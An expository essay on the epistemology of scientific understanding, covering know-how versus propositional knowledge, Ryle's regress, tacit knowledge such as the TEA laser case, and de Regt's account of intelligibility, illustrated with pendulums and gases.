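# Pragmatic understanding, knowledge by acquaintance and skill in scientific modelling

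## Knowing that, knowing how and knowing a thing

People have scientific understanding when some part of the world makes sense to them in the way science aims at. Some philosophers think this consists of knowing enough true propositions that are well supported and fit together. Others think it also takes skill, or a direct familiarity with things that no list of truths could replace. The disagreement matters especially for models, because scientists learn a great deal by building and adjusting them, and may not be able to write down everything they learn that way.

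A pendulum can illustrate the positions. A weight on a string of length L takes a time T, its period, to swing out and back. For small swings T = 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Three hypothetical people know different things about the pendulum. The memorizer can recite the formula from a textbook. The reasoner can say at once that making the string four times as long doubles the period, from about 2.0 seconds at 1 metre to about 4.0 seconds at 4 metres, because the period is proportional to the square root of the length. The builder has made and swung many pendulums and can tell a slow one from a fast one by eye, but may never have seen the formula.

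The memorizer has propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is the case. The reasoner has know-how, which is knowledge of how to do something, in this case how to work out what a change in length would do. The builder has knowledge by acquaintance, which is knowledge of a thing through direct awareness of it, rather than knowledge of truths about it. Bertrand Russell, who made the term famous, used it more strictly. Real people don't divide this neatly. The builder plainly has some know-how too, and a sceptic will say that the reasoner just knows one more proposition than the memorizer, that the period grows with the square root of the length. Philosophers still dispute whether all know-how is knowledge of facts.

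Ordinary English uses "know" for knowing that, knowing how and knowing a thing. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, distinguishes three readings of the sentence "Mary knows the New York City subway system." Mary may be familiar with the actual trains and stations. She may know many propositions about the routes and their history, which someone who had never seen the subway could also know. Or she may know how the system works, meaning how its parts depend on one another. Grimm connects this last reading with understanding and provisionally classes it as know-how. The label needs some care, since knowing how a pendulum works and knowing how to make one are not obviously the same.

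### How understanding differs from knowledge

To understand something is, roughly, to grasp how its parts depend on one another or how it depends on other things. Knowledge can be much more isolated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining just by looking, without knowing why or what rain is. Understanding even a small event, such as a coffee cup tipping over, means connecting it with another, such as a knee hitting the table.

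Understanding also comes in degrees. An experienced physicist understands Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, better than her graduate student does, and the student understands it better than the first-year class. Most philosophers think that knowing a single proposition does not come in degrees, so the memorizer either knows the formula or doesn't. A few hold that propositional knowledge has degrees as well.

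The third difference is the most contested. Telling someone that the train leaves at 4:15 normally gives them that knowledge, but a teacher who explains how diabetes works cannot be sure the class will understand it. Hannon (2021), in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, discusses a well-known example from Duncan Pritchard, in which a father tells his young son that a house burned down because of faulty wiring. Pritchard argues that the boy now knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Grimm makes the same point with the coffee example. Someone who has only heard that the knee caused the spill may be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether the cup would have stayed upright without any knock.

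Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a person who arrives late and says "traffic". The listener seems to understand at once, on testimony alone, but already knows how traffic delays people. The boy lacks that kind of knowledge about wiring. The two cases are compatible because testimony can supply a missing piece to someone who has the rest. They leave open whether the father could bring his son to understand just by telling him more (about current, heat, insulation), or whether the boy would at some point have to do something with what he had heard.

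Some philosophers have proposed a further difference, that luck can rule out knowledge without ruling out understanding. Suppose a reader in a library full of falsified histories happens to pick up the one accurate book. Pritchard and others think this reader understands the events but does not know why they happened. There is little evidence for this contrast. Hannon reports an experiment by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2018), in which each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman watching a blacksmith. In the lucky version she correctly believes that a hammer blow burst a chestnut, though on almost any other occasion the heat of the anvil would have burst it first. Some participants rated her knowledge and others her understanding, and the ratings did not differ significantly in any version. This is evidence about how people use the two words, and only indirectly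 about the states themselves.

### Why philosophers of science set understanding aside

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science rarely asked these questions. The leading account of explanation came from Carl Hempel, who belonged to the logical empiricists, a movement that wanted to describe science in terms of logic and observation. In a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim, Hempel treated a scientific explanation as a valid argument. Its premises state at least one general law and the particular circumstances, and its conclusion states what needed explaining. For example, from the law that a pendulum's period is 2π√(L/g) and the fact that this pendulum's string is 1 metre long, we can deduce that its period is about 2.0 seconds. The argument is valid whether or not anyone follows it.

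De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* that a theory can explain a phenomenon without any mention of a person, but we can't speak of understanding the phenomenon without referring to someone who understands it. Hempel concluded that words such as "comprehensible" belong to "the psychological and pragmatic aspects of explanation" and have no place in its logic. This reflected a legitimate worry, since people can find bad explanations very satisfying, as conspiracy theories show, and good ones unsatisfying.

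The reply that eventually prevailed is that Hempel confused states that involve a subject with states that are merely subjective. Michael Scriven observed in 1962 that teachers test understanding objectively all the time, in examinations. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 for linking explanation to an objective kind of understanding. Knowledge also has a psychological side, because it requires belief, but few people think this makes it a matter of taste. Around the turn of the century, epistemologists such as Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig began to argue that their field had concentrated on knowledge at the expense of understanding, which they considered more valuable. In philosophy of science, the shift came with Henk de Regt, who argued from 2004 that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding itself.

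Another motive was that, as Baumberger (2019) notes in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, much of what science achieves rests on models that contain falsehoods. On the standard analysis, nobody can know a falsehood, so some philosophers concluded that knowledge was the wrong concept for describing this achievement.

### Explanatory, objectual and pragmatic understanding

Later literature distinguishes several kinds of understanding. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something happens, usually by grasping a correct explanation of it. For example, a climate scientist may understand why the Earth's mean surface temperature has risen so quickly. Objectual understanding is broader. It is understanding a subject or phenomenon by grasping how its parts depend on one another. Baumberger's example is understanding climate change with climate models, which involves far more than answering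 one why-question.

Pragmatic understanding consists in, or is shown by, the ability to do things skilfully with something. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, gives the example of a specialist who can find tumours in X-ray images. A layperson sees grey shapes in the same image, but the specialist has learned through deliberate practice to scan it, classify what is there and make a judgement. This is a skill because it is an ability for a particular task that people acquire by practice and exercise intentionally. Ordinary eyesight is also an ability, but most people have it without practice. The specialist may not be able to say which features indicate a tumour.

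One person can have all three kinds. A clockmaker may understand why a pendulum clock runs slow in hot weather (the rod expands, and a longer pendulum swings more slowly), understand in general what a pendulum's period depends on, and be good at regulating clocks. It is an open question whether the kinds are separate or one underlies the others.

### Models, targets and Dellsén's account

A model is a system that someone builds or chooses for study, and its target is the part of the world they use it to learn about. On what Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, calls the received view, the model does its work by representing the target, though some philosophers now think this puts the emphasis in the wrong place. Models can be physical objects, like the one Watson and Crick built of DNA, or mathematical. A standard mathematical example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators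 and prey:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of prey, say hares, and y the number of predators, say lynx. Without lynx, the hares multiply at rate α, and β governs how fast the lynx eat them. The lynx die off at rate γ, and δ governs how much their numbers gain from the hares they eat. The equations become a model of hares and lynx only once someone has specified that x and y stand for their numbers.

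Nearly all models involve idealization, the deliberate omission or distortion of something in the target. The pendulum formula describes a weight with no size on a string with no mass, swinging through a tiny angle in a vacuum. No real pendulum is like this, and one released at 60 degrees from the vertical takes about 7 percent longer to complete a swing than the formula gives. So someone who has memorized the formula strictly knows only that pendulums come close to it under certain conditions.

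*Beyond Explanation* (Dellsén 2020) gives the standard account of objectual understanding in terms of models. On this account, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive dependency model of it (or of the parts that matter in the context). A dependency model represents what the phenomenon depends on and what it does not. Causation is the most familiar kind of dependence, but Dellsén allows others, such as one fact holding in virtue of another. How much someone understands is proportional to how accurate and comprehensive their model is, and context sets the threshold for saying that they understand outright. A modeller may be able to cover more dependencies by accepting some distortion, or keep the model accurate by leaving some dependencies out. Dellsén reserves "idealization" for the first trade-off and calls the second "abstraction",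 and either can increase a person's understanding.

For a pendulum, the dependency model would show that the period depends on length and gravity but not on the mass of the weight. Information about what does not matter counts as part of understanding, which sets the account apart from those that require explanation. One example is the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that describes the strength of electromagnetic forces. Dellsén argues that if nothing explains why the constant has that value, a physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better without gaining an explanation. Another example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons keep to fixed orbits. The orbits explain the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off. Nothing in the model explains the orbits, but it still improved people's understanding of the atom. The Bohr example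 seems weaker, since one could reply that giving off light of those wavelengths is something atoms do, so the model does explain something about them. Dellsén does not claim that the argument from brute facts like the constant is conclusive either, because someone who thinks understanding requires explanation can always deny that the physicist's understanding has grown.

In the more recent *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, Linnemann and Michels (2026) accept the basic idea but find it too coarse. They point out that someone could grasp that hare and lynx numbers depend on each other, and on the four rates, without grasping that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, with the lynx following the hares. A bare diagram of dependencies leaves out this information, which the equations contain. Similarly, an arrow from the pendulum's length to its period doesn't show that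 the period varies with the square root of the length. Linnemann and Michels would repair the account by including finer-grained dependency models and by requiring scientists to be aware of where their models stop being reliable.

### What grasping adds

Finer detail does not help with the memorizer, though, who already knows the whole formula, including the square root. If the memorizer still falls short of understanding, what is missing must be "grasp", the word philosophers use for whatever a person who understands an explanation or a model has beyond believing it. Dellsén deliberately leaves the term as a placeholder, and allows that a person might hold a dependency model in mind simply as a set of propositions.

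Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, tries to show that grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that it is correct. His example is a block sliding down a frictionless ramp. Gravity pulls the block straight down, the ramp pushes on it at right angles to the surface, and the two forces add up to one that points down the slope. A student can learn from a teacher to draw the ramp's push correctly every time, and can know that the answer is right, with no real sense of why a stationary ramp should push on anything. Strevens argues that this student knows the correct explanation but does not fully grasp it.

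Strevens concludes that grasping something is an ability, specifically the ability to recognize instances of it. Learning a further proposition, such as a definition, may not give the student this ability. Strevens uses an example from biology. Many population models assume that animals mate at random. Where animals in fact mate with their neighbours, modellers correct for the error by entering a number smaller than the real head count, called the "effective population". A student might memorize the definition of effective population and repeat it on request without any idea how to use it to solve a problem.

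Emily Sullivan disputes that this makes understanding more than propositional knowledge. She argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to get the colour right if it changes. If so, a student who can only recite may know less than it seems, and would need more and better knowledge of the usual kind. Hommen (2025) goes further than Strevens in the opposite direction, holding in *Poetic Understanding and Scientific Knowledge* that models can give scientists direct acquaintance with the phenomena themselves, and that part of what they learn this way is hard to put into words.

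Suppose the memorizer goes on to learn every relevant truth about pendulums and the idealized model of them, including how the period varies, where the formula fails, how to hang the weight, and how a long pendulum looks when it swings. Would the memorizer still lack any part of understanding the model or its target? If so, is the missing part the reasoner's ability or the builder's acquaintance with pendulums?

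## Know-how and skill

Suppose that what the memorizer lacks is the reasoner's ability to work out what a longer string would do. This would show that understanding takes more than knowing truths only if know-how differs from knowledge of truths. Intellectualists deny that it differs, because they hold that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a proposition about how to do it. If they are right, an account of understanding as skill may turn out to be an account of propositional knowledge.

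Bengson (2017) points out in *The Unity of Understanding* that people understand ballet and nuclear fission as well as how to do things, so settling this dispute about know-how would not by itself give us a theory of understanding. The dispute still matters to philosophers who explain understanding as skill, because they usually contrast skill with knowledge of facts and their explanations depend on that contrast.

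### Ryle's regress argument

The modern debate goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Ryle argued against the idea that people act intelligently only when they first consider some proposition and then use it to guide what they do. He imagines a good chess player who teaches a bad one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The bad player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't notice which maxim fits the position or doesn't see how to apply it. Another maxim about when to apply the others wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one too.

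Philosophers disagree about how to turn this thought into a strict argument. One common version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out, has three premises:

1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition. (This is intellectualism.)
2. Anyone who does something uses their know-how to do it.
3. Anyone who uses their knowledge of a proposition contemplates that proposition.

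Suppose a player castles. She uses her know-how (premise 2), which is knowledge of some proposition (premise 1), so she contemplates that proposition (premise 3). But contemplating a proposition is also something she does, so it requires know-how too. That know-how is knowledge of a further proposition, which she must also contemplate, and so on without end. Nobody could do all this in a finite time, so nobody could ever castle. Since people do castle, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejects intellectualism.

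Intellectualists reject the other two premises. Premise 2 is plausible only for intentional actions. Ryle's clown uses know-how when he tumbles on purpose, but a clumsy man who trips does not. If contemplation can happen unintentionally, the regress stops after one step. Premise 3 looks even less plausible. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without thinking about it, yet still acts on the knowledge that this opens the door.

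These replies seem to defeat the argument as stated, but they don't address the case of the bad chess player. People can apply what they know well or badly, even when they do it without deliberation. If applying it well takes know-how, and this know-how is just more propositional knowledge, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can answer that a good application is evidence of know-how without any further know-how guiding it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. Jason Stanley adds that Ryle has the same problem, because if using a fact is an extra act that takes know-how, then using one's know-how should be an extra act too.

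Ryle also adapts a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds another premise, that if the original premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, but still can't see that the conclusion follows. If explanations are arguments, as Hempel thought, this pupil could know every line of an explanation and still not understand it. Stanley replies that someone who won't draw the conclusion hasn't understood the word "if". That reply depends on a controversial theory of meaning, and it resembles Sullivan's claim that people who can only recite know less than they seem to.

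Ryle's regress argument refutes the view that people act intelligently by first consulting propositions, and some readers think that is all he meant it to do. It doesn't refute the view that know-how is propositional knowledge people use without consulting it, though defenders of that view still have to explain which proposition the bad chess player is missing.

### Knowing a way to do it

For decades most philosophers sided with Ryle. According to Cath (2019) in *Knowing How*, the traditional view was that know-how is not propositional knowledge of any kind, and that it is some kind of ability or complex disposition. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked both claims in 2001.

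They began with grammar. To know where the piano is, Marie must know a proposition that answers the question "Where is the piano?" The sentence "Marie knows how to play the piano" has much the same form, so it should mean that she knows a proposition that answers the question "How could I play the piano?" She doesn't need every answer. Someone with a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta. This gives the following analysis:

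A person knows how to do F if and only if, for some way w of doing F, the person knows that w is a way for them to do F.

English grammar is weak evidence on its own. French and Italian speakers can say that Marie "knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowledge that never takes a that-clause. Defenders of the analysis reply that a correct translation must be true in the same circumstances as the English sentence, whatever its grammar.

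A more serious problem is that the analysis seems too weak. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim." The beginner believes this, and it's true. She now knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim, but she would sink if she tried it. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, makes the same point about football, where a spectator may know that the striker should kick the ball in a certain way without knowing how to score.

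Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner doesn't know this proposition under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something, and it can greatly affect what people do. A man who sees himself in a mirror with burning trousers, but doesn't recognise himself, may think "that man's trousers are on fire" and carry on calmly. He acts once he thinks "my trousers are on fire". Similarly, a swimmer and a spectator can know the same fact about a stroke, but only the swimmer thinks of the stroke in the way that guides her limbs.

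Critics find this obscure or circular. John Koethe objected in 2002 that thinking of a stroke "practically" may just be knowing how to do it, in which case the analysis explains know-how in terms of itself. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes can't solve the problem at all. Stanley later tried to do without them by distinguishing two senses of "could". In his view, the beginner has learned only that she could swim that way after training, whereas know-how requires knowing that she could do it in her present physical state. Glick offers the counterexample of a good swimmer who has forgotten how to swim, though her body hasn't changed. When she watches a film of herself from the day before, she learns that she can, in her present state, swim exactly like that, but she still doesn't know how to swim and would drown.

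Carlotta Pavese, who has done much of the recent work on skill, offers a more informative reply. She compares practical ways of thinking to computer programs. A program for sorting a list reduces the task to operations the machine can already carry out, such as comparing two items and swapping them. Likewise, a person thinks of a task practically when she breaks it into parts she can already perform and combines them in ways she can manage. The account is not circular, because she can perform the most basic parts without knowing how to do the whole task. But it means that nobody can think of a task practically without being able to do it.

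Pavese can keep know-how propositional only by building ability into the way a person grasps the proposition. For the question about understanding, that concession may matter more than whether know-how is called propositional. The reasoner has broken the effect of a longer string into steps he can take: he works out how many times longer the string is, finds the square root, and multiplies the period by it. If Pavese is right, he knows a proposition in a way that the memorizer doesn't, and the memorizer can't come to know it that way just by hearing more sentences.

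### Instructors, lucky performers and H.M.

Stanley and Williamson give the example of a ski instructor who knows how to perform a stunt but can't perform it. Similarly, a pianist who has lost both arms seems to keep her know-how but lose her ability. Followers of Ryle reply that she keeps a general ability and lacks only what she needs to exercise it. This reply is slightly strained for the pianist but fits an instructor with a broken leg quite well. An instructor who could never do the stunt may know only how people in general do it, not how to do it herself. Intellectualists who accept Pavese's account also need some such distinction, because they too tie know-how to ability.

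Luck is a problem for both sides. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie can annoy Joe whenever she tries, but she doesn't know how to annoy him. Ability is therefore not enough for know-how, and this is widely agreed.

An example from Yuri Cath suggests, by contrast, that know-how can exist without the matching propositional knowledge. Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a book that its disgruntled author has filled with false instructions, except on the one page Charlie happens to read. On the usual view, a belief that is true by this sort of luck isn't knowledge, yet Charlie seems to know how to change a bulb. Stanley replies that people are just as willing to attribute knowledge of other kinds when someone is right by luck. If a teacher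 hands out slips with the names of different cities, one child may be said to know the capital of Austria just because her slip has Vienna on it. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019) tested such judgements experimentally and got mixed results, so intuitions about Charlie are weak evidence.

The most famous case is that of a man researchers called H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed parts of his temporal lobes to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form any new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner gave him a mirror-drawing task, in which he had to trace a star between two outlines while seeing his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. The mirror reverses some directions, so a movement that looks right takes the pencil the wrong way. *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* explains that researchers usually score the task by the time taken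 and by how often the line crosses a border.

H.M. practised the task for 30 trials over three days, according to AtlanticOER's *Introduction to Memory*. He became faster and made fewer errors within each day and from one day to the next, although he had no memory of doing the task before. Milner recalls in an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2013) that he learned "at a normal rate", but the original report gave no figures for healthy people. In later experiments with other motor tasks, H.M. started worse than healthy volunteers but improved steadily.

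Many philosophers and neuroscientists conclude that the brain stores skills separately from facts, and that know-how therefore isn't propositional knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) dispute this in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*. They stress that H.M. needed fresh instructions each time before he could start. In their view, a skilled person must at least know what to do to begin, as an archer knows to fit the arrow to the bow. They conclude that H.M. improved his "motor acuity", the precision of a movement once a person has selected it, but did not acquire a skill. They grant that acuity may not require knowledge of facts. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, see an apparent contradiction, because Stanley and Krakauer argue that skill depends on knowledge while treating the two as separate kinds of thing.

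H.M. seems to have learned part of a skill. The instructions were no better on the third day than on the first, so they can't explain why he improved. But nobody has shown that he could have done the task without knowing any facts. Mirror drawing is also very different from scientific reasoning. The reasoner has to remember the pendulum formula, and H.M. could hardly have learned a new formula by practice.

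### Ability, skill, habit and virtue

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "skill", "ability" and "know-how" for the same thing, as Ryle often did. An ability is just the power to do something, and a person can have it without the know-how, as Susie does. Miller (2022) argues in *Epistemic Actions, Abilities and Knowing-How* that seeing and hearing need not involve know-how either, because they need not involve a learned technique.

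Skill, unlike talent, requires practice. Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, gives the example of the Baroque painter Artemisia Gentileschi, who inherited a knack for painting but became one of the most skilled painters of her time only through years of training. Stuart draws on Pavese's work in his account of pragmatic understanding. Skill arguably goes beyond know-how too. Bengson notes that a novice and a master both know how to play chess, but only the master is skilled at it, and her grasp extends to unfamiliar positions. One could reply that the master simply knows how to play well.

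Habits also come from repetition, but Ryle distinguishes them from skills by how people acquire them. Drill teaches a recruit to slope arms without thinking, while training teaches him to read a map and to notice and correct his own mistakes. Some experiments support a distinction of this kind. *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* cites evidence that rats and humans learn both by associating an action with its outcome and by associating it only with whatever triggers it. The second kind of learning produces habits.

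Aristotle distinguished skill from virtue by how deliberate mistakes reflect on a person. A pianist who plays wrong notes on purpose, perhaps to make children laugh, may be showing how skilled she is, whereas someone who treats people unjustly on purpose is less just than someone who does so by accident. Stanley and Krakauer take this to show that people exercise skills intentionally, and use it to argue that skills involve knowing what to do.

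Even so, someone can be an intellectualist about know-how without being one about skill, which Pavese treats separately in *Skill in Epistemology II*. In their later paper *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson describe skill as a disposition to gain knowledge rather than a body of knowledge, which would explain how a skilled player can cope with a situation she has never met. They also say that a scientist knows one theory to be better than another through her skill at assessing theories. This is surprisingly close to Ryle, who called the scientist "primarily a knower-how" because nobody can discover facts without knowing how to investigate. The two sides still disagree about what skill is, but both hold that scientific knowledge depends on it.

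### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that scientists rely on a great deal that they don't put into words. He called this tacit knowledge, meaning what people know and use but have not stated, and perhaps cannot. His slogan was that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is cycling. A rider who starts to tip over stays upright by steering into the fall. For a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the turn should be a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride.

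Polanyi thought that skilled people leave such things unstated because their attention is elsewhere. Someone hammering a nail feels the handle press against the palm and uses that feeling to guide the blow, but focuses on the nail. A pianist who starts focusing on her fingers may stumble. Equipment can also fail when it is moved without the people who know how to run it. In Hungary, Polanyi watched an imported machine for blowing light bulbs fail for a year to make one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

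The sociologist Harry Collins studied the problem more systematically in the early 1970s. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new carbon dioxide laser, the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, which sends an electrical discharge across gas at atmospheric pressure. Collins interviewed scientists at British and North American laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He found nobody who had made one work from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all dealt personally with people from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and some scientists failed even with expert help.

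The written sources did not give the length of one important wire. The laser needed a short connection between its upper electrode and the capacitors that stored the charge, which meant mounting heavy components in an awkward position. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected but not how far apart they are. Anyone who copied the layout of a working laser would get the length right, perhaps without realizing that it mattered. Rivalry also led some scientists to give visitors truthful but incomplete information. The study shows that competent physicists with access to the literature could lack something they needed. It can't show that written instructions would always have failed, because Collins studied a small number of laboratories and relied largely on what their staff told him.

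It is less clear that they lacked anything non-propositional. "Keep this wire short" is easy to write down once someone has noticed that it matters. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished knowledge that people merely happen not to state from knowledge that resists being stated. The length of the wire is the first kind, as are trade secrets and things an expert wrongly assumes everyone knows. Balancing on a bicycle is harder to classify, because scientists can describe how it works but human riders can't use the description. Collins's strongest claim was that nobody knows how to make explicit the knowledge people pick up only by living in a society, such as how to ride in traffic, where drivers and cyclists depend on changing local conventions about who gives way.

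Written instructions are also insufficient for a more general reason. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, points out that following a manual is itself a skill, since the reader must already know, for instance, what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill needed its own instructions, the instructions would never end. This is Ryle's regress again, and it is more convincing here because people do have to read and apply a manual. So no manual can be enough for a reader who has no skills, but it may still be possible to write down any particular piece of a laser builder's knowledge.

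Intellectualists go further and argue that even knowledge nobody can put into words may be propositional. Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1968 that knowing how to do something differs from knowing how to explain it, and that the best practitioner need not be the best teacher. Stanley and Krakauer describe a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but can't say how he does it. He can still throw a few punches and say "this is how you fight a southpaw". He knows that this is true, so on their view he has propositional knowledge that he can express only by demonstrating it.

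Ryle had already dismissed as a "shuffle" an earlier version of this idea, which held that skilled people know the rules of their craft "implicitly". He objected that someone might have all this implicit knowledge and still perform like a fool. The boxer's sentence has a related weakness, because a novice can hear it, believe it and still lose the fight. The owner of a working laser could likewise point to it and say "this is how you build one". An experienced builder might spot the short wire at once, while someone who had never wired a circuit would not know where to look.

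## Understanding as the ability to use a theory

People can have all the written material about a theory and still be unable to use it, as can happen with a laser. Henk de Regt bases his account of scientific understanding on this point. De Regt and Dieks (2003) introduced the account in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, partly to make sense of how much ideas about understanding have changed over the history of science. De Regt developed it fully in a 2017 book.

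### De Regt's criteria

De Regt distinguishes understanding a phenomenon, which means having an adequate explanation of it, from understanding a theory, which means being able to use it. He connects them in his Criterion for Understanding Phenomena, which in slightly simplified form is:

Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent.

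De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, define intelligibility as the value that scientists attach to those qualities of a theory that make it easier for them to use. This makes it sound like a matter of taste, so de Regt adds an objective test:

A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognize its qualitatively characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations.

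Passing the test shows that a theory is intelligible to someone, but the theory may also be intelligible to someone who fails, because de Regt allows other tests, especially in fields whose theories aren't mathematical.

In *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity*, De Haro and de Regt (2018) argue that understanding a phenomenon requires an intelligible theory because nobody can read an explanation directly from a theory. Quantum mechanics, for example, doesn't list facts about real hydrogen atoms, so physicists have to build a model of the atom by choosing suitable idealizations and approximations. De Haro and de Regt think physicists learn to choose well through training and practice, and that no strict rules or algorithms could replace this tacit skill.

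### Heating a gas

De Regt's standard example comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. According to the kinetic theory, a gas consists of a huge number of molecules moving in all directions. Its temperature is proportional to their average energy of motion, and its pressure is the force their impacts exert on each unit of area of the walls. Suppose someone heats a gas in a closed, rigid vessel.

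1. The heat gives the molecules more energy.
2. They therefore move faster on average.
3. Because they move faster, they hit the walls harder. They also hit them more often, since they take less time to cross the vessel.
4. The pressure therefore rises.

Now suppose someone pushes in a piston, making the vessel smaller while the temperature stays the same. The molecules move no faster than before, so they hit the walls no harder. But they have less room, so more of them strike each square centimetre every second, and the pressure rises again.

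This qualitative reasoning requires no calculation, though one can follow. Heating the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) doubles the average energy of the molecules. Energy depends on the square of speed, so their typical speed grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The molecules then hit the walls 1.41 times as hard and as often, which doubles the pressure. Someone who can do only the qualitative reasoning won't know that the pressure doubles, but will know that it rises and why.

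Steps 1, 2 and 4 follow almost directly from the theory's claims about temperature and pressure. Step 3 requires skill. The reasoner has to picture the gas as small balls flying across an empty box. This picture is literally false, because a molecule in ordinary air travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre before it hits another one. The collisions don't matter for this problem, but the statements of the theory listed above don't include this, and a beginner who worried about the collisions might get stuck.

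Applying the theory to a piston also takes some judgement. Molecules that bounce off an advancing piston gain speed, which is why a bicycle pump gets warm. Halving the volume of air doubles its pressure if the heat can escape, but multiplies it by about 2.6 if none does. Someone who has only learned "less volume, more pressure" may not think to ask which case this is.

A sceptic will point out that all of this has now been stated in propositions, such as "Ignore the collisions between molecules" and "check whether heat can escape". That's true, so the example can't support De Haro and de Regt's strong claim that no rules could replace the skill. But a student who has read these two sentences must still recognize the next problem to which they apply, so the dispute about Ryle's regress arises again.

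### Why intelligibility varies

Whether a theory passes de Regt's test depends on who is using it. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger criticized Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics, which used abstract arrays of numbers, because nobody could visualize what it described. Schrödinger preferred his own theory of waves in space. De Regt regards visualization as one tool among many. It helps people who think well in pictures, while others may get the same insight from symmetries or familiar mathematics. A theory can therefore become intelligible as scientists acquire new skills, even if the theory itself stays the same.

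This doesn't make intelligibility subjective, since there is a fact about whether a particular group can foresee what a theory implies. But the argument from model-building shows only that somebody needs skill to produce an explanation. Others who later understand the phenomenon may not need the same skill, because they might receive the finished model from someone else. De Regt's first criterion leaves this open, as it requires only that "there is" an explanation resting on an intelligible theory. To show that understanding itself is a skill, he needs cases in which people have the explanation and still don't understand the phenomenon.

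### Khalifa and Newman on knowing an explanation

De Regt's main example is a student who has memorized Bernoulli's principle (roughly, that faster-moving air exerts less pressure) and knows all the relevant background conditions, but can't use them to explain why jets can fly. De Haro and de Regt add a student who correctly answers that global warming happens "because of the greenhouse effect" but can say nothing more.

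Kareem Khalifa thinks such cases don't call for a new theory of understanding. In a 2012 paper, which Newman (2013), in *EMU and inference*, examines in detail, Khalifa argued that philosophers can capture everything important about scientific understanding by talking about knowledge of explanations. On this view, someone who understands why a gas's pressure rose knows three things:

- that the facts that do the explaining are true (the molecules sped up);
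- that the fact to be explained is true (the pressure rose);
- of some link between them, that it is the correct explanatory link (faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often).

Khalifa replies to de Regt that the student who knows Bernoulli's principle lacks only ordinary deductive reasoning, which philosophers don't need to build into a special account of understanding. Grimm had proposed that people who understand can anticipate how a change in one thing would change another. Khalifa answers that this is just knowledge of what would have happened if things had been different, which James Woodward's theory of explanation already covers.

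Newman disagrees, and imagines giving a child and two groups of students an explanation of flight that Khalifa uses. Because a wing is curved on top and flat underneath, air moves faster above it than below, and the slower air presses harder. (This is incomplete at best, since planes can also fly upside down.) Newman's four-year-old daughter knows what the words mean, trusts her father and can repeat every sentence, but cannot say how a hang-glider stays up. Newman's philosophy students have forgotten most of their physics, but they see that greater pressure from below pushes the wing up, and that the same is true of hang-gliders. A few students who have studied more physics can work out what would happen if the wing were twice as large.

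Newman concludes that the daughter knows the explanation without understanding it, whereas the philosophy students understand it. They know both that the difference in pressure produces lift and how it does so. Newman thinks deduction alone can't explain this contrast, because the students have to pick out which properties of a plane matter and recognize them in a different object. Newman also thinks de Regt sets the standard for understanding too high, at the level of the physics students. This criticism seems unfair, since de Regt's test explicitly doesn't require exact calculation, and the philosophy students might well pass it.

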